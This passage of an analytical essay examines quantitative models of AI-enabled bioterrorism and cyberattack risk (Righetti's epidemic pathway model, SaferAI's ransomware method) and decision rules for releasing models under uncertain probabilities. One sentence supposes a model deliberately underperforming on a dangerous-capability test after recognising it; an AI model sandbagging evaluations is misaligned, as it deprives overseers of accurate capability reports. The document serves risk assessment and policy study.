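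He leaves the third parameter unchanged, even though the scenario includes better attack plans, because he thinks two effects roughly cancel. AI helps people get past practical obstacles, but the people who newly become able to do the laboratory work are less exceptional than those who already could, and so more likely to make mistakes elsewhere.

The size of the risk, as opposed to the increase, depends mostly on willingness and deaths. People with doctorates account for about three quarters of the attacks in the baseline. For them, the upper limit of the 90% range is 100 times the lower one for willingness and for deaths, ten times for the number of people and for the share able to do the work, four times for spread and 2.5 times for practical obstacles. If the parameters are independent, willingness and deaths account for about three quarters of the variance in expected deaths on this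 route, on a logarithmic scale, and laboratory ability for about a tenth. Even a perfect laboratory trial would therefore leave most of the uncertainty in place.

The evidence on willingness is poor. In one estimate, Righetti takes 13 recorded cases from about 30 years in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins, assumes that half involved science graduates, and divides the yearly number by 21 million graduates. That gives about one person in 100 million per year. In another, he compares the feared attack with plots to assassinate American presidents. An appendix lists 32 plots since the Second World War in an adult population that averaged 175 million, which is about one plot per 400 million people per year. The main text misstates this as 32 plots per 400 million, which makes the rate about 30 times too high. The estimated risk is directly proportional to his final rates,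 but these combine several comparisons by judgement, so it is unclear how much the error raised them.

He could also have relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, which included a question about willingness. Its median for people with doctorates was about one in 100,000 per year, over 30 times his figure. He gave the survey little weight because some answers seemed absurd, including two that implied one person in 1,000. His decision was reasonable, but an analyst who trusted the survey would have reported a far higher risk with the same model.

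### From a trial to the first parameter

The share of people able to do the work depends on how long they keep trying. Righetti looked at past terrorist plots, the survey, and records of how long people stick to diets and gym memberships, and concluded that about half give up each time the required effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about a third would continue to three months and 8% to a year. The survey's medians imply that most of the science graduates who would succeed today are people who persist for at least a year. AI would therefore raise the total most if it let people succeed within three to six months, when more of them are still trying.

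The Active Site trial is the closest available test, although it lasted only eight weeks and most participants were undergraduates. It found no increase in the share who completed the core tasks, but it cannot quite rule out that mid-2025 models would pass the first of the two tests. At the upper end of its interval, the success rate with AI would be about 17%, compared with 6.6% without it, a rise of just over ten percentage points.

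Righetti describes a future trial with 100 participants and asks readers to assume that another group replicates it. Replication would be important because a single trial of that size could easily miss a real difference. If the true success rates were 1% in one half of the participants and 11% in the other, a standard test would find a significant difference only about one time in three.

### The review by eleven people

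Righetti asked six experts and five superforecasters to replace his numbers with their own. He chose experts who had published different views, including Gary Ackerman, who helped build the POICN database of past incidents. Each participant spent about five hours on the task and gave a range for every parameter. They then saw the overall estimate the model calculated from their answers and could give a different one. Afterwards they read a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own.

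| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance, median reviewer | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Deaths per year, median reviewer | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The close agreement is weaker support than it looks. The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasons before giving their own, and he acknowledges that this could anchor them. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's, so at least one of the two was far too confident.

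In their written comments, some reviewers thought people with technical degrees less likely to become extremists because they tend to be better off, while others thought them more likely. Three reviewers considered it too speculative to assume that AI would make more people willing to try, the assumption behind the last row of the table of changes. Five doubted that the parameter for practical obstacles was useful at all. One reviewer wrote that the process seemed to compound errors and added, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

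The experts' median answers were also not quite consistent with each other. Their median estimate of the chance of an epidemic tripled with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Each median can come from a different expert, so the medians together may not match any one expert's view.

### Adding safeguards

All these figures describe AI without safeguards, because Righetti wanted to help decision-makers judge how useful safeguards are. A developer can add safeguards to the estimates by identifying which parameter each one changes. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests reduces the share of people AI enables to do the work, and customer vetting by suppliers reduces the share who overcome practical obstacles.

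Suppose a filter denies AI help to 90% of the people who would misuse it. If the other 10% are typical, the filter removes 90% of the added risk, and the yearly chance of an epidemic falls from 1.14% to about 0.26%. But people who can get around a filter are probably more capable than average. If they account for half of the added attacks, the chance falls only to about 0.65%. Users can remove the built-in refusals from a model with public weights, so the yearly chance could stay close to 1.14%. It could also stay that high with a well-protected model if another developer offered an equally capable one without a filter.

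Righetti concludes that the risk "demands action, but not overreaction". He favours targeted safeguards that preserve the benefits for medicine, and notes that governments must also weigh tens of thousands of deaths a year against other threats to public health. On the British risk matrix, the rise from 0.15% to 1.05% a year would move the attack up a single likelihood band.

### One threat model among many

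Righetti chose to model very small groups because they are among the least able to succeed today, which gives AI the most room to make a difference. The model covers epidemics because they can kill far more people than other biological attacks. These choices exclude states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, laboratory accidents, agents that do not spread between people, and chemical weapons.

He also estimated a worse case in which AI makes an attack more likely to spread and more deadly. The number of capable people stays the same, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only to 1.3%, but the median number of deaths reaches 52,000 a year. Almost all of the further increase in deaths comes from raising the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

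He suggests treating his estimate for small groups as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at this level. Adding other kinds of attackers can only raise the total, but the estimate is a lower bound only if the figure for small groups is not too high. Overestimating willingness tenfold would be enough to make it too high.

### SaferAI's method for cyberattacks

Righetti's model cannot use an ordinary test score, because its starting point is a trial with people. SaferAI, the non-profit behind *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tries to connect scores to harm directly. It has built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks with a method that has six steps:

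1. Define scenarios by attacker, target and type of attack, such as a criminal group that attacks a small company with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.
3. Estimate every value for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Choose a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, as an indicator for each value that AI could change.
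5. Ask experts how the value would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a stated difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for yearly damage.

The estimate of harm depends mostly on the fifth step. For one ransomware scenario, SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts to give estimates, discuss them and estimate again. It used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. SaferAI joined the answers for tasks of increasing difficulty into a curve that converts any score into an estimate of damage.

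The estimated damage rose with the scores. The uncertainty rose too, because experts had direct evidence about AI systems of late 2025 but had to forecast what better ones would do. The estimated damage also depended much more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores, probably because BountyBench has harder and more realistic tasks. A developer could use results like this to decide which tests are worth running.

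SaferAI also measured how much each step holds attackers back, using the logarithm of the chance of success at that step. For example, if an attacker has a 10% chance at one step, 50% at the next and 80% at the last, the natural logarithms are about −2.3, −0.7 and −0.2. The first step accounts for 2.3 of the total of 3.2, or 72% of the difficulty. In the ransomware scenario, the ranking of steps by difficulty changed as AI improved, so a defence aimed at today's hardest step may matter less against attackers with a better model.

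The study of one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, so SaferAI tested whether language models could estimate the values for others. On the scenario that experts had also estimated, the language models' probabilities were reasonably close to the experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were more conservative. The risk model multiplies these quantities, so a difference in any of them changes the estimated harm in proportion. One comparison also cannot show that language models would do well in biology, where they would have fewer real attacks to learn from.

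SaferAI acknowledges that it has not yet checked its models against records of real attacks. It also assumes that defences stay the same while attackers get better AI, and that the steps in an attack are independent, which can make completing all of them look much harder than it is.

### What changes for biology and nuclear material

SaferAI has begun to extend the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For cyberattacks, the benchmark tasks resemble what attackers do, since both take place on a computer. In biology, a question set measures the quality of a model's advice, which somebody still has to carry out. Experts would have to estimate how a score affects laboratory success, and the virologists who forecast the Active Site trial poorly predicted how many novices would succeed. Laboratory trials could provide a few measurements of how scores relate to success,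 but only for the models they tested.

Companies suffer cyberattacks often enough for analysts to compare a model's forecasts with what happens, but nobody can do that for deliberately caused epidemics. Models of such epidemics are also harder to publish in full. SaferAI plans to publish all nine cyber models, whereas Righetti withheld part of his reasoning about spread because it was sensitive and offered it only to some decision-makers. Outsiders can change his number for spread in his online calculator but cannot fully check it.

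AI would change a smaller part of the calculation for nuclear terrorism. In Bunn's model, a group that has acquired a weapon or material has a 40% chance of turning it into a working weapon. Even if AI raised this to 100%, the yearly chance of an explosion would rise only 2.5 times, from 3.4% to about 8.6%, because the group would still have to obtain the material and deliver the weapon. AI could make a larger relative difference in Mueller's calculation, in which a group must overcome 20 obstacles and has a 50% chance of overcoming each. If AI removed five of them, the group would be 32 times as likely to succeed, but its chance would still be only about one in 33,000. The relative effect of AI depends on which nuclear model an analyst starts with, and a test of an AI system's knowledge could not show which is right. Data on thefts and on the security of nuclear sites would probably be more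 useful.

### How far to trust the results

The published figures can look much more exact than they are. Righetti puts baseline deaths at between 146 and 35,000 a year. The upper limit is about 240 times the lower one, so giving the lower one to three digits is meaningless. Most of his inputs are also judgements that he adjusts "holistically", and no such model can include a route to an attack that its author has not thought of.

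But these weaknesses are easier to find because he wrote the model down. A reader can spot the reversed label, the slip in the assassination rate and the three different values for practical obstacles, and work out how much each matters. If an expert had just said "about 1% a year", the same errors could have been behind the estimate and nobody would have known. The model also breaks the general argument about whether AI is dangerous into narrower questions, such as whether easier success would make more people willing to try. Laboratory researchers don't have evidence on that question, but intelligence agencies may.

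SaferAI cites the risk assessment of nuclear reactors as a precedent. In 1979, the American regulator partly rejected the findings of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. Yet the study had correctly identified small faults, more than dramatic failures, as the main source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such faults. Engineers then improved the method over decades using data on real failures. Analysts of deliberate epidemics will hopefully never have such data.

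These models, like Bunn's, are probably more reliable for comparisons than for totals. If willingness is ten times lower than Righetti assumes, both of his estimates fall tenfold, but AI still multiplies the risk by about seven. That ratio depends mainly on how many more people become able to do the work and how many more become willing, and trials can measure only the first. A developer can therefore be more confident in comparing two safeguards than in estimating how many lives either would save.

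A simpler alternative is to describe a new AI system to experts in detail and ask them directly how much harm it would do. They could consider things that a benchmark score leaves out, and they would not have to estimate a dozen unfamiliar quantities, but their reasons would be harder to inspect. Righetti's review combined the two approaches by asking for the parameters first and an overall estimate afterwards. Several reviewers gave an overall estimate that differed from the one their parameters implied. When that happens, the developer can ask the reviewer which of the two to believe, and why.

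## Rules for choosing when probabilities are known only as ranges

Even with laboratory trials, expert forecasts and a pathway model, a developer may only be able to say that the risk lies between two numbers that differ a hundredfold. It still has to decide whether to release its AI model. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation, which sometimes lead to different decisions.

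### An example with one probability

Suppose that releasing an AI model without safeguards would add *p* to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, the average toll in Righetti's model. Release would also bring benefits worth 5,000 lives a year, for example through faster medical research. Safeguards would remove 90% of the added risk but reduce the benefits to 4,000 lives a year, because filters block some useful work. Holding the model back would bring no benefits and add no risk.

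The net value of each option, in lives per year, is its benefit minus the expected deaths:

- Free release: 5,000 − 2,500,000*p*
- Release with safeguards: 4,000 − 250,000*p*
- Holding back: 0

If the developer knew *p*, it could pick the option with the highest expected value. Free release and safeguards are equally good when 2,250,000*p* = 1,000, so *p* ≈ 0.044%. Free release is best below that figure, safeguards are best between it and 1.6%, and holding back is best above 1.6%.

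But this developer can only defend a range for *p*, from 0.01% to 1%:

| | Net value if *p* = 0.01% | Net value if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Free release | 4,750 | −20,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 3,975 | 1,500 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 |

### Sets of probabilities

The usual way to represent such a range is as a set of probabilities that all fit the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one exact probability. When new evidence arrives, every member updates by the ordinary rules, and the committee's range may narrow.

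A puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows why one probability may not be enough. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue, and the second only if blue is more likely than red. No single probability can justify both choices, but a dislike of unknown odds can. Another explanation is that people suspect that whoever offers the bet knows more than they do.

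In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Isaac Levi (1999) distinguishes two reasons for using a set of probabilities. He calls a probability imprecise if a person is committed to one exact figure but cannot identify it, and indeterminate if the person sees no good reason to settle on one. A developer with almost no data on attackers is probably in the indeterminate position, so thinking more carefully about its own opinions would not produce an exact number.

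The range of probabilities should not be too wide. Someone who allows every probability from 0% to 100% will still have that full range after seeing any ordinary amount of evidence, because some starting values are so extreme that the evidence barely changes them. To learn anything from a trial, a developer has to exclude some values by judgement beforehand.

### Maximin expected value

A cautious developer could look at the worst expected value of each option and pick the option whose worst is highest. This is maximin expected value, and the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave it a mathematical foundation in 1989. In symbols, the developer chooses the option *d* that achieves

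max over *d* of [min over *p* of *E*(*d*, *p*)]

where *E*(*d*, *p*) is the expected value of option *d* if the probability is *p*. In the example the three worst values are −20,000, 1,500 and 0, so the developer releases with safeguards.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet a short list of conditions chooses as if following this rule. One condition is uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on blue might have no chance of winning, and so might a bet on yellow. Tossing a fair coin to decide between them guarantees a one in three chance of winning, whatever the mix of marbles.

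The rule compares options by their worst expected values, which are less extreme than their worst outcomes. The worst outcome of any release is 2.5 million deaths, even if *p* is one in a trillion, so a developer who compared worst outcomes would never release anything.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Puppe and Schlag (2006) describe this as a central objection to maximin over outcomes, and it also applies to maximin over expected values. A developer using the rule would make the same choice however much evidence it had that *p* was near 0.01%, as long as it could not exclude 1%. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a policy problem in which maximin favours the status quo whatever the data show.

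Maximin can also select an option that is not best under any probability in the set. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is known only to be between 28% and 70%. One of six bets pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and maximin selects it because its worst case is the highest. But for every probability in the range, some other bet has an expected payoff of at least 2.4.

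### Ruling options out

Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, keeps only the options that are best for at least one probability in the set. In the release example, it excludes holding back because release with safeguards is better throughout the range. Free release and release with safeguards remain because each is best for some values of *p*.

The statistician Peter Walley preferred a weaker rule, maximality, which excludes an option only if a single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. The two rules agree in this example, but they would differ if the safeguards removed half the risk and reduced the benefits to 2,400. Free release would then beat safeguards whenever *p* was below 0.208%, and holding back would beat them whenever *p* was above 0.192%. Safeguards would never be the best option, so E-admissibility would exclude them. Maximality would allow them, because neither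 alternative beats them across the whole range.

Troffaes gives an argument for E-admissibility in such cases. If the developer tossed a fair coin between free release and holding back, the expected value would be 2,500 − 1,250,000*p*, which is 100 lives a year better than the clumsy safeguards at every value of *p*. Levi also favours E-admissibility, but he doesn't rely on this argument because he thinks choices between such lotteries are the exception in real life. He objects that maximality considers only which option wins each comparison and ignores by how much.

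Both rules can leave a developer with several options and no way to choose between them. Levi then allows a second criterion, such as choosing the option with the best worst case, which here selects safeguards. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* gives names to the two stages. Preferring safeguards to holding back is "objectively rational" because every probability in the set supports it, while preferring safeguards to free release is only "subjectively rational" because it depends on comparing worst cases.

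Another objection concerns series of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15, so a person may reasonably refuse either. But someone who refuses both gives up the certain gain of 5 from accepting both. Elga concluded that probabilities should be exact, though he later acknowledged that at least one rule for imprecise probabilities forbids refusing both bets. Levi answered a similar worry of Walley's by saying that someone who expects both choices should consider them together. A developer that releases several models a year has the same reason to plan its releases as a group.

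### Hurwicz's weighting

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between the best and worst cases. The decision-maker picks a weight *α* between 0 and 1 and scores each option as

*α* × best value + (1 − *α*) × worst value

With *α* = 0, this is maximin. With *α* = 0.5, safeguards score about 2,740 and free release scores −7,625. Free release scores higher only if *α* is above about 0.965, so even a fairly optimistic developer would use safeguards.

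Nothing in the evidence determines *α*, so two developers with the same data and the same values could make opposite choices. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. Suppose two filters are equally good if the risk is very low or very high, but the second saves 2,000 more lives a year if the risk is moderate. Hurwicz's rule rates them equal, although the second is never worse. The blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) shows that the conditions from which Hurwicz derived such rules are inconsistent with a requirement to prefer the second filter. Gaspars-Wieloch also found that the rule can give illogical results, and proposed combining it with an average over all the scenarios.

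### Minimax regret

Regret is how much less the chosen option is worth than the option that would have been best. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1951, the developer works out the largest regret for each option and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, net values change linearly with *p*, so each option's largest regret is at one end of the range.

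| | Regret if *p* = 0.01% | Regret if *p* = 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | 0 | 21,500 | 21,500 |
| Release with safeguards | 775 | 0 | 775 |
| Holding back | 4,750 | 1,500 | 4,750 |

Safeguards win again. At worst, the developer gives up 775 lives a year that free release would have saved.

Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* why planners often prefer regret to maximin. If one scenario is terrible whatever the planner does, maximin selects the option that is least bad in that scenario, even if the options hardly differ there and differ greatly in every other scenario. For a developer, the terrible scenario might be that a rival has already published an equally dangerous model. Regret counts only the differences the developer's own choice makes, which is close to the idea of marginal risk.

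Both rules give a different answer if the safeguards are weaker. Suppose they remove only 50% of the added risk, so that their net value is 4,000 − 1,250,000*p*:

| | Net value if *p* = 0.01% | Net value if *p* = 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | 4,750 | −20,000 | 20,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 3,875 | −8,500 | 8,500 |
| Holding back | 0 | 0 | 4,750 |

Holding back has the best worst case and the lowest maximum regret, so maximin and minimax regret both favour it. The two rules would disagree if the developer could show that *p* was at most 0.5%. The worst value for a release with safeguards would then be −2,250, and maximin would still favour holding back. But the maximum regret would be 2,250 for a release with safeguards and 4,750 for holding back, so minimax regret would favour the release.

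The main objection to minimax regret is that an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone at the company with the weaker safeguards suggests another kind of release, with benefits worth 10,000 lives a year and three times the added risk of free release. It would save 9,250 lives a year if *p* were 0.01% and lose 65,000 if *p* were 1%, so its largest regret rules it out. But adding it to the list raises the largest regret of holding back from 4,750 to 9,250, while that of safeguards stays at 8,500, so minimax regret now favours releasing with safeguards. Anderson and Zachary warn that people can exploit this, and a manager who wanted a release could add a reckless proposal to the list.

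They also point out that a minimax rule may replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. In the example, the decision depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are often the numbers analysts know least about.

### The Bayesian reply

Many statisticians and economists think a decision-maker should average over the range instead. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the chance of an epidemic is 0.505%, and the developer can calculate expected values as usual. Savage himself gave the best-known argument for this view when he proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if they had a single set of probabilities. Minimax regret breaks one of those conditions when adding an option that isn't chosen changes the choice among the others.

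Bayesians can also argue that the other rules implicitly assume probabilities. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* describes a policy problem in which minimax regret leads to the same choice a Bayesian would make if their average were the midpoint of the possible values. The midpoint of a range from 0.01% to 1% is 0.505%, about 50 times the lower end. A developer who uses minimax regret to avoid estimating a probability may therefore be acting as if they had chosen a fairly pessimistic one.

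The main objection to averaging is that someone has to decide how plausible each value of *p* is, and assumptions that sound neutral can give different averages. If every value between 0.01% and 1% is equally plausible, the average is 0.505%. If each tenfold step is equally plausible, so that *p* is as likely to be between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, the average is about 0.21%. Both assumptions favour releasing with 90% safeguards. If only 50% safeguards are available, the first favours holding back and the second favours releasing with them, for a gain of about 1,300 lives a year.

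Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of making exact predictions from assumptions that nobody can support. One form is "dueling certitudes", in which analysts reach contradictory predictions from different assumptions. Bunn's and Mueller's estimates of nuclear terrorism come close to this, although Bunn presented his figures as only one plausible set. Manski would rather report the whole range and show how much each further assumption narrows it. A Bayesian developer can do something similar by repeating the calculation with several reasonable averages. If they all lead to the same choice, the developer does not need to decide which is right.

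### Robustness without a full range

In the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory, the analyst starts from a best estimate and a minimum acceptable result, and asks how wrong the estimate could be before an option falls short of that minimum. Suppose the best estimate of *p* is 0.1% and the developer wants a net gain of at least 1,000 lives a year. Free release meets this requirement until *p* reaches 0.16%, so the estimate could be too low by a factor of 1.6. With 90% safeguards, the estimate could be too low by a factor of 12. Holding back never meets the requirement.

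With 50% safeguards the factor is 2.4, so info-gap still favours a release with safeguards, whereas maximin and minimax regret favour holding back. But if the developer required only a result no worse than zero, holding back would be the most robust option, because it meets that requirement at any value of *p*. The info-gap answer therefore depends on the target the developer picks. Critics such as the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich also object that the method starts from a best estimate, although analysts use it because they have no estimate they trust.

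Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems with many uncertain quantities, such as water supply and climate policy. Analysts simulate a plan in thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, revise it and test it again. In the release example, releasing with safeguards does worse than holding back whenever the added risk remaining after safeguards exceeds 0.16% a year. The developer could then add a way to detect that the safeguards are failing and a commitment to restrict access if they do.

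This method is good at finding weak points in plans and improving them. Its main drawback is that it usually ends with a set of trade-offs between plans, so the developer needs another rule to choose a plan. It also covers only the futures the analysts thought to simulate.

### When a study is worth doing

A study can improve a decision only if some possible result would change it. In the example with 90% safeguards, the developer would switch to free release only if it learned that *p* was probably below about 0.044%. Narrowing the range from 0.01–1% to 0.1–0.5% would be a considerable scientific advance, but it would not change the release decision.

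*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of learning by how much it reduces the largest regret. Learning *p* exactly would reduce that regret to zero, from 775 lives a year with 90% safeguards or from 4,750 with 50% safeguards, so the same study would be worth about six times as much with the weaker safeguards. What a developer loses by waiting also matters. A developer with strong safeguards can release the model while the study continues. One with weak safeguards would hold the model back anyway, so it loses nothing more by waiting for the result.

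Studying the safeguards may be more useful than studying the attackers. If the upper end of the range stays at 1%, maximin favours release if safeguards remove at least 84% of the added risk, and minimax regret favours it if they remove at least 65%. A developer can hire people to try to get around its filters and measure how often they succeed. This is much easier than finding out how many people want to cause an epidemic, though it does not show exactly what share of real attacks the filters would prevent.

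Larger studies do not always narrow the range of probabilities. Manski distinguishes statistical error, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain even with an unlimited sample. Estimating how many people would attempt an attack is an identification problem for any laboratory trial.

Studies can also be wrong, and the National Academies committee wants analysts to allow for false alarms and missed warnings when they value information. Suppose that a developer with 50% safeguards thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, so it plans to hold back. A study is available that correctly reports a low risk 90% of the time:

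- If the study wrongly reports a high risk as low 10% of the time, a low result leaves a 10% chance that the risk is high. The average *p* is then about 0.11%, and releasing with safeguards gains about 2,600 lives a year.
- If it wrongly reports a high risk as low 50% of the time, a low result leaves a 36% chance that the risk is high. The average *p* is about 0.36%, so the developer should still hold back.

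The second study provides real evidence, but no result from it would change the choice, so it is worthless for this decision.

New evidence can widen a range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task, and the developer has no idea whether it lacks the ability or recognised the test and held back. Some members of the "committee" will find the failure reassuring and others will see it as a warning, so they may disagree more than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dilation weakens a standard result that free information is never expected to make a decision worse. The developer would do better to find out first whether the model can recognise the test.

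### Precautionary principles

Many laws and treaties contain some form of precautionary principle. Under a weak version, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious threat. Every rule discussed so far is compatible with that. Under a strong version, nobody should take an action that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle is paralysing, because every option carries risks. Suppose the developer refuses any option whose harm could exceed 4,000 lives a year, counting both deaths and lost benefits. Free release fails because it could cause 25,000 deaths, and holding back fails because it gives up benefits worth 5,000 lives. Safeguards that remove 90% of the risk pass, because the harm would be at most 3,500 lives. But if the safeguards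 remove only 50%, they fail too, and the principle forbids all three options.

Sunstein thinks people usually miss this because they notice some risks and overlook others. The news would cover the victims of an epidemic, but nobody could name the patients who died because a drug arrived two years late. He supports a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which it can be reasonable to guard against the worst case if its probability is unknown and the precautions are not too burdensome.

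The philosopher Daniel Steel defended a broader principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires a precaution to be consistent (the principle must not also forbid it) and efficient (it should not sacrifice more than necessary). Releasing with safeguards meets both requirements if the safeguards are 90% effective. If they are 50% effective, the developer would have to relax its limit until some option passed, and at a limit of 6,000 lives a year, only holding back would pass.

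Steel's version avoids the paralysis, but its recommendation depends heavily on where the developer sets the limit. People may also reject the assumption that a life lost to a delayed medicine counts the same as a life lost in an attack. Someone who thinks contributing to a killing is much worse than failing to prevent a death would give more weight to holding back the release. Developers that invoke precaution rarely say which version they mean.

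### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

The example assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, but that number is also uncertain. If there were a one in a thousand chance that the epidemic would kill all eight billion people instead, the average death toll would rise from 2.5 million to about 10.5 million. At *p* = 1%, even a release with 90% safeguards would then lead to the loss of about 6,500 lives a year, and the developer would hold back under both maximin and minimax regret. The choice depends on whether the chance of everyone dying is one in a thousand or one in a million, which the developer could not determine by experiment.

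The economist Martin Weitzman studied an extreme form of this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If the probability of ever larger disasters falls too slowly, the expected loss has no finite value unless the analyst assumes a largest possible loss, as with deaths from international terrorist attacks. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the result depends on special assumptions, including a very fat tail and a very strong aversion to risk. He also argued that society can often learn about a danger in time to respond. That point is weaker for an epidemic, which can spread in weeks, than for climate change.

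Taken further, this reasoning lets tiny probabilities outweigh everything else. Suppose someone claims that a release has a one in a billion chance of ending humanity and thereby preventing 10 million billion future lives. The expected loss is 10 million lives, far more than any benefit in the example. But someone could just as easily claim that the same model has a one in a billion chance of saving humanity. The decision would then depend on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can estimate.

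One response is to ignore any probability below a set threshold, such as one in a million. But small risks add up. If 10,000 separate decisions each carry a one in two million chance of catastrophe, each falls below the threshold, but together they carry a chance of about 0.5%. Another response is to limit how much value any outcome can have, which means treating the loss of ten billion lives as less than ten times as bad as the loss of one billion.

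These puzzles are a good reason to distrust an argument that depends entirely on an extreme outcome. They do not undermine the original example, because its lowest probability is one in 10,000 a year and engineers routinely protect people against much smaller risks.

### Choices that cannot be reversed

All the rules so far treat the release as a single choice, but a developer can often revise its decision later, for example by relaxing a filter that turns out to be unnecessary. Releasing weights is an exception, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

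Suppose the developer will learn after one year whether *p* is 0.01% or 1%, and that the model will be in use for ten years. For simplicity, publishing the weights has the same yearly benefits and risks as free release, and the safeguards on a hosted model remove 90% of the added risk. The table gives the total net value over ten years if the developer picks the best available option once it knows *p*:

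| Choice in the first year | If *p* = 0.01% | If *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 47,500 | −200,000 |
| Host the model without safeguards | 47,500 | −6,500 |
| Host the model with safeguards | 46,725 | 15,000 |

Starting with safeguards loses 775 lives if the risk is low. If the risk is high, starting with safeguards saves 21,500 lives compared with hosting the model without them, and 215,000 compared with publishing the weights. A developer who maximises expected value should therefore host without safeguards only if the chance of the high risk is below about 3.5%, and publish the weights only if it is below about 0.36%. The second threshold is about ten times lower because publishing the weights cannot be reversed.

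Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". It exists only if the developer will learn something and is willing to act on it. The developer would learn almost nothing from a year without an attack, so it would have to rely on trials, monitoring or tests of the safeguards. It might also find it hard to tighten a filter once paying customers rely on the model, in which case hosting without safeguards is less reversible than assumed in the table.

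Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. Patients may die while a filter blocks useful research, and relaxing the filter a year later will not help them. Publishing the weights may also bring larger benefits than hosting the model, because researchers can adapt the weights and use them without the developer's permission. Larger benefits would raise the 0.36% limit. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model during that year, the risk will be permanent whatever the developer decides.

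## How developers have made release decisions

AI developers rarely publish calculations of how many deaths a release might cause or prevent. The leading developers instead set a limit in advance, which can be a level of risk or a level of ability, and compare each new model with it.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is the highest probability of a stated harm that a decision-maker will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

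AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are easier to test than risk thresholds but don't show how much risk a company is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then use a risk model to work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. It would make most of its decisions by testing for those abilities, because risk estimates are still too unreliable.

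Righetti's model can illustrate the second step. Suppose a regulator allowed a release to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. With Righetti's values, each extra 1% of science graduates who can do the laboratory work adds

20,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.26 × (0.03 / 1,000,000) × 0.2 ≈ 0.03% per year

The model would reach the limit if it enabled about another 3% of graduates to do the work, so that would be the capability threshold. If easier success also doubled the share of graduates willing to try, the threshold would fall to about 1%. Safeguards that removed 90% of the added risk would raise the threshold from 3% to about 30%. A rise of 3 percentage points would be hard to detect. A trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 4%, and the Active Site trial had 153 people in total.

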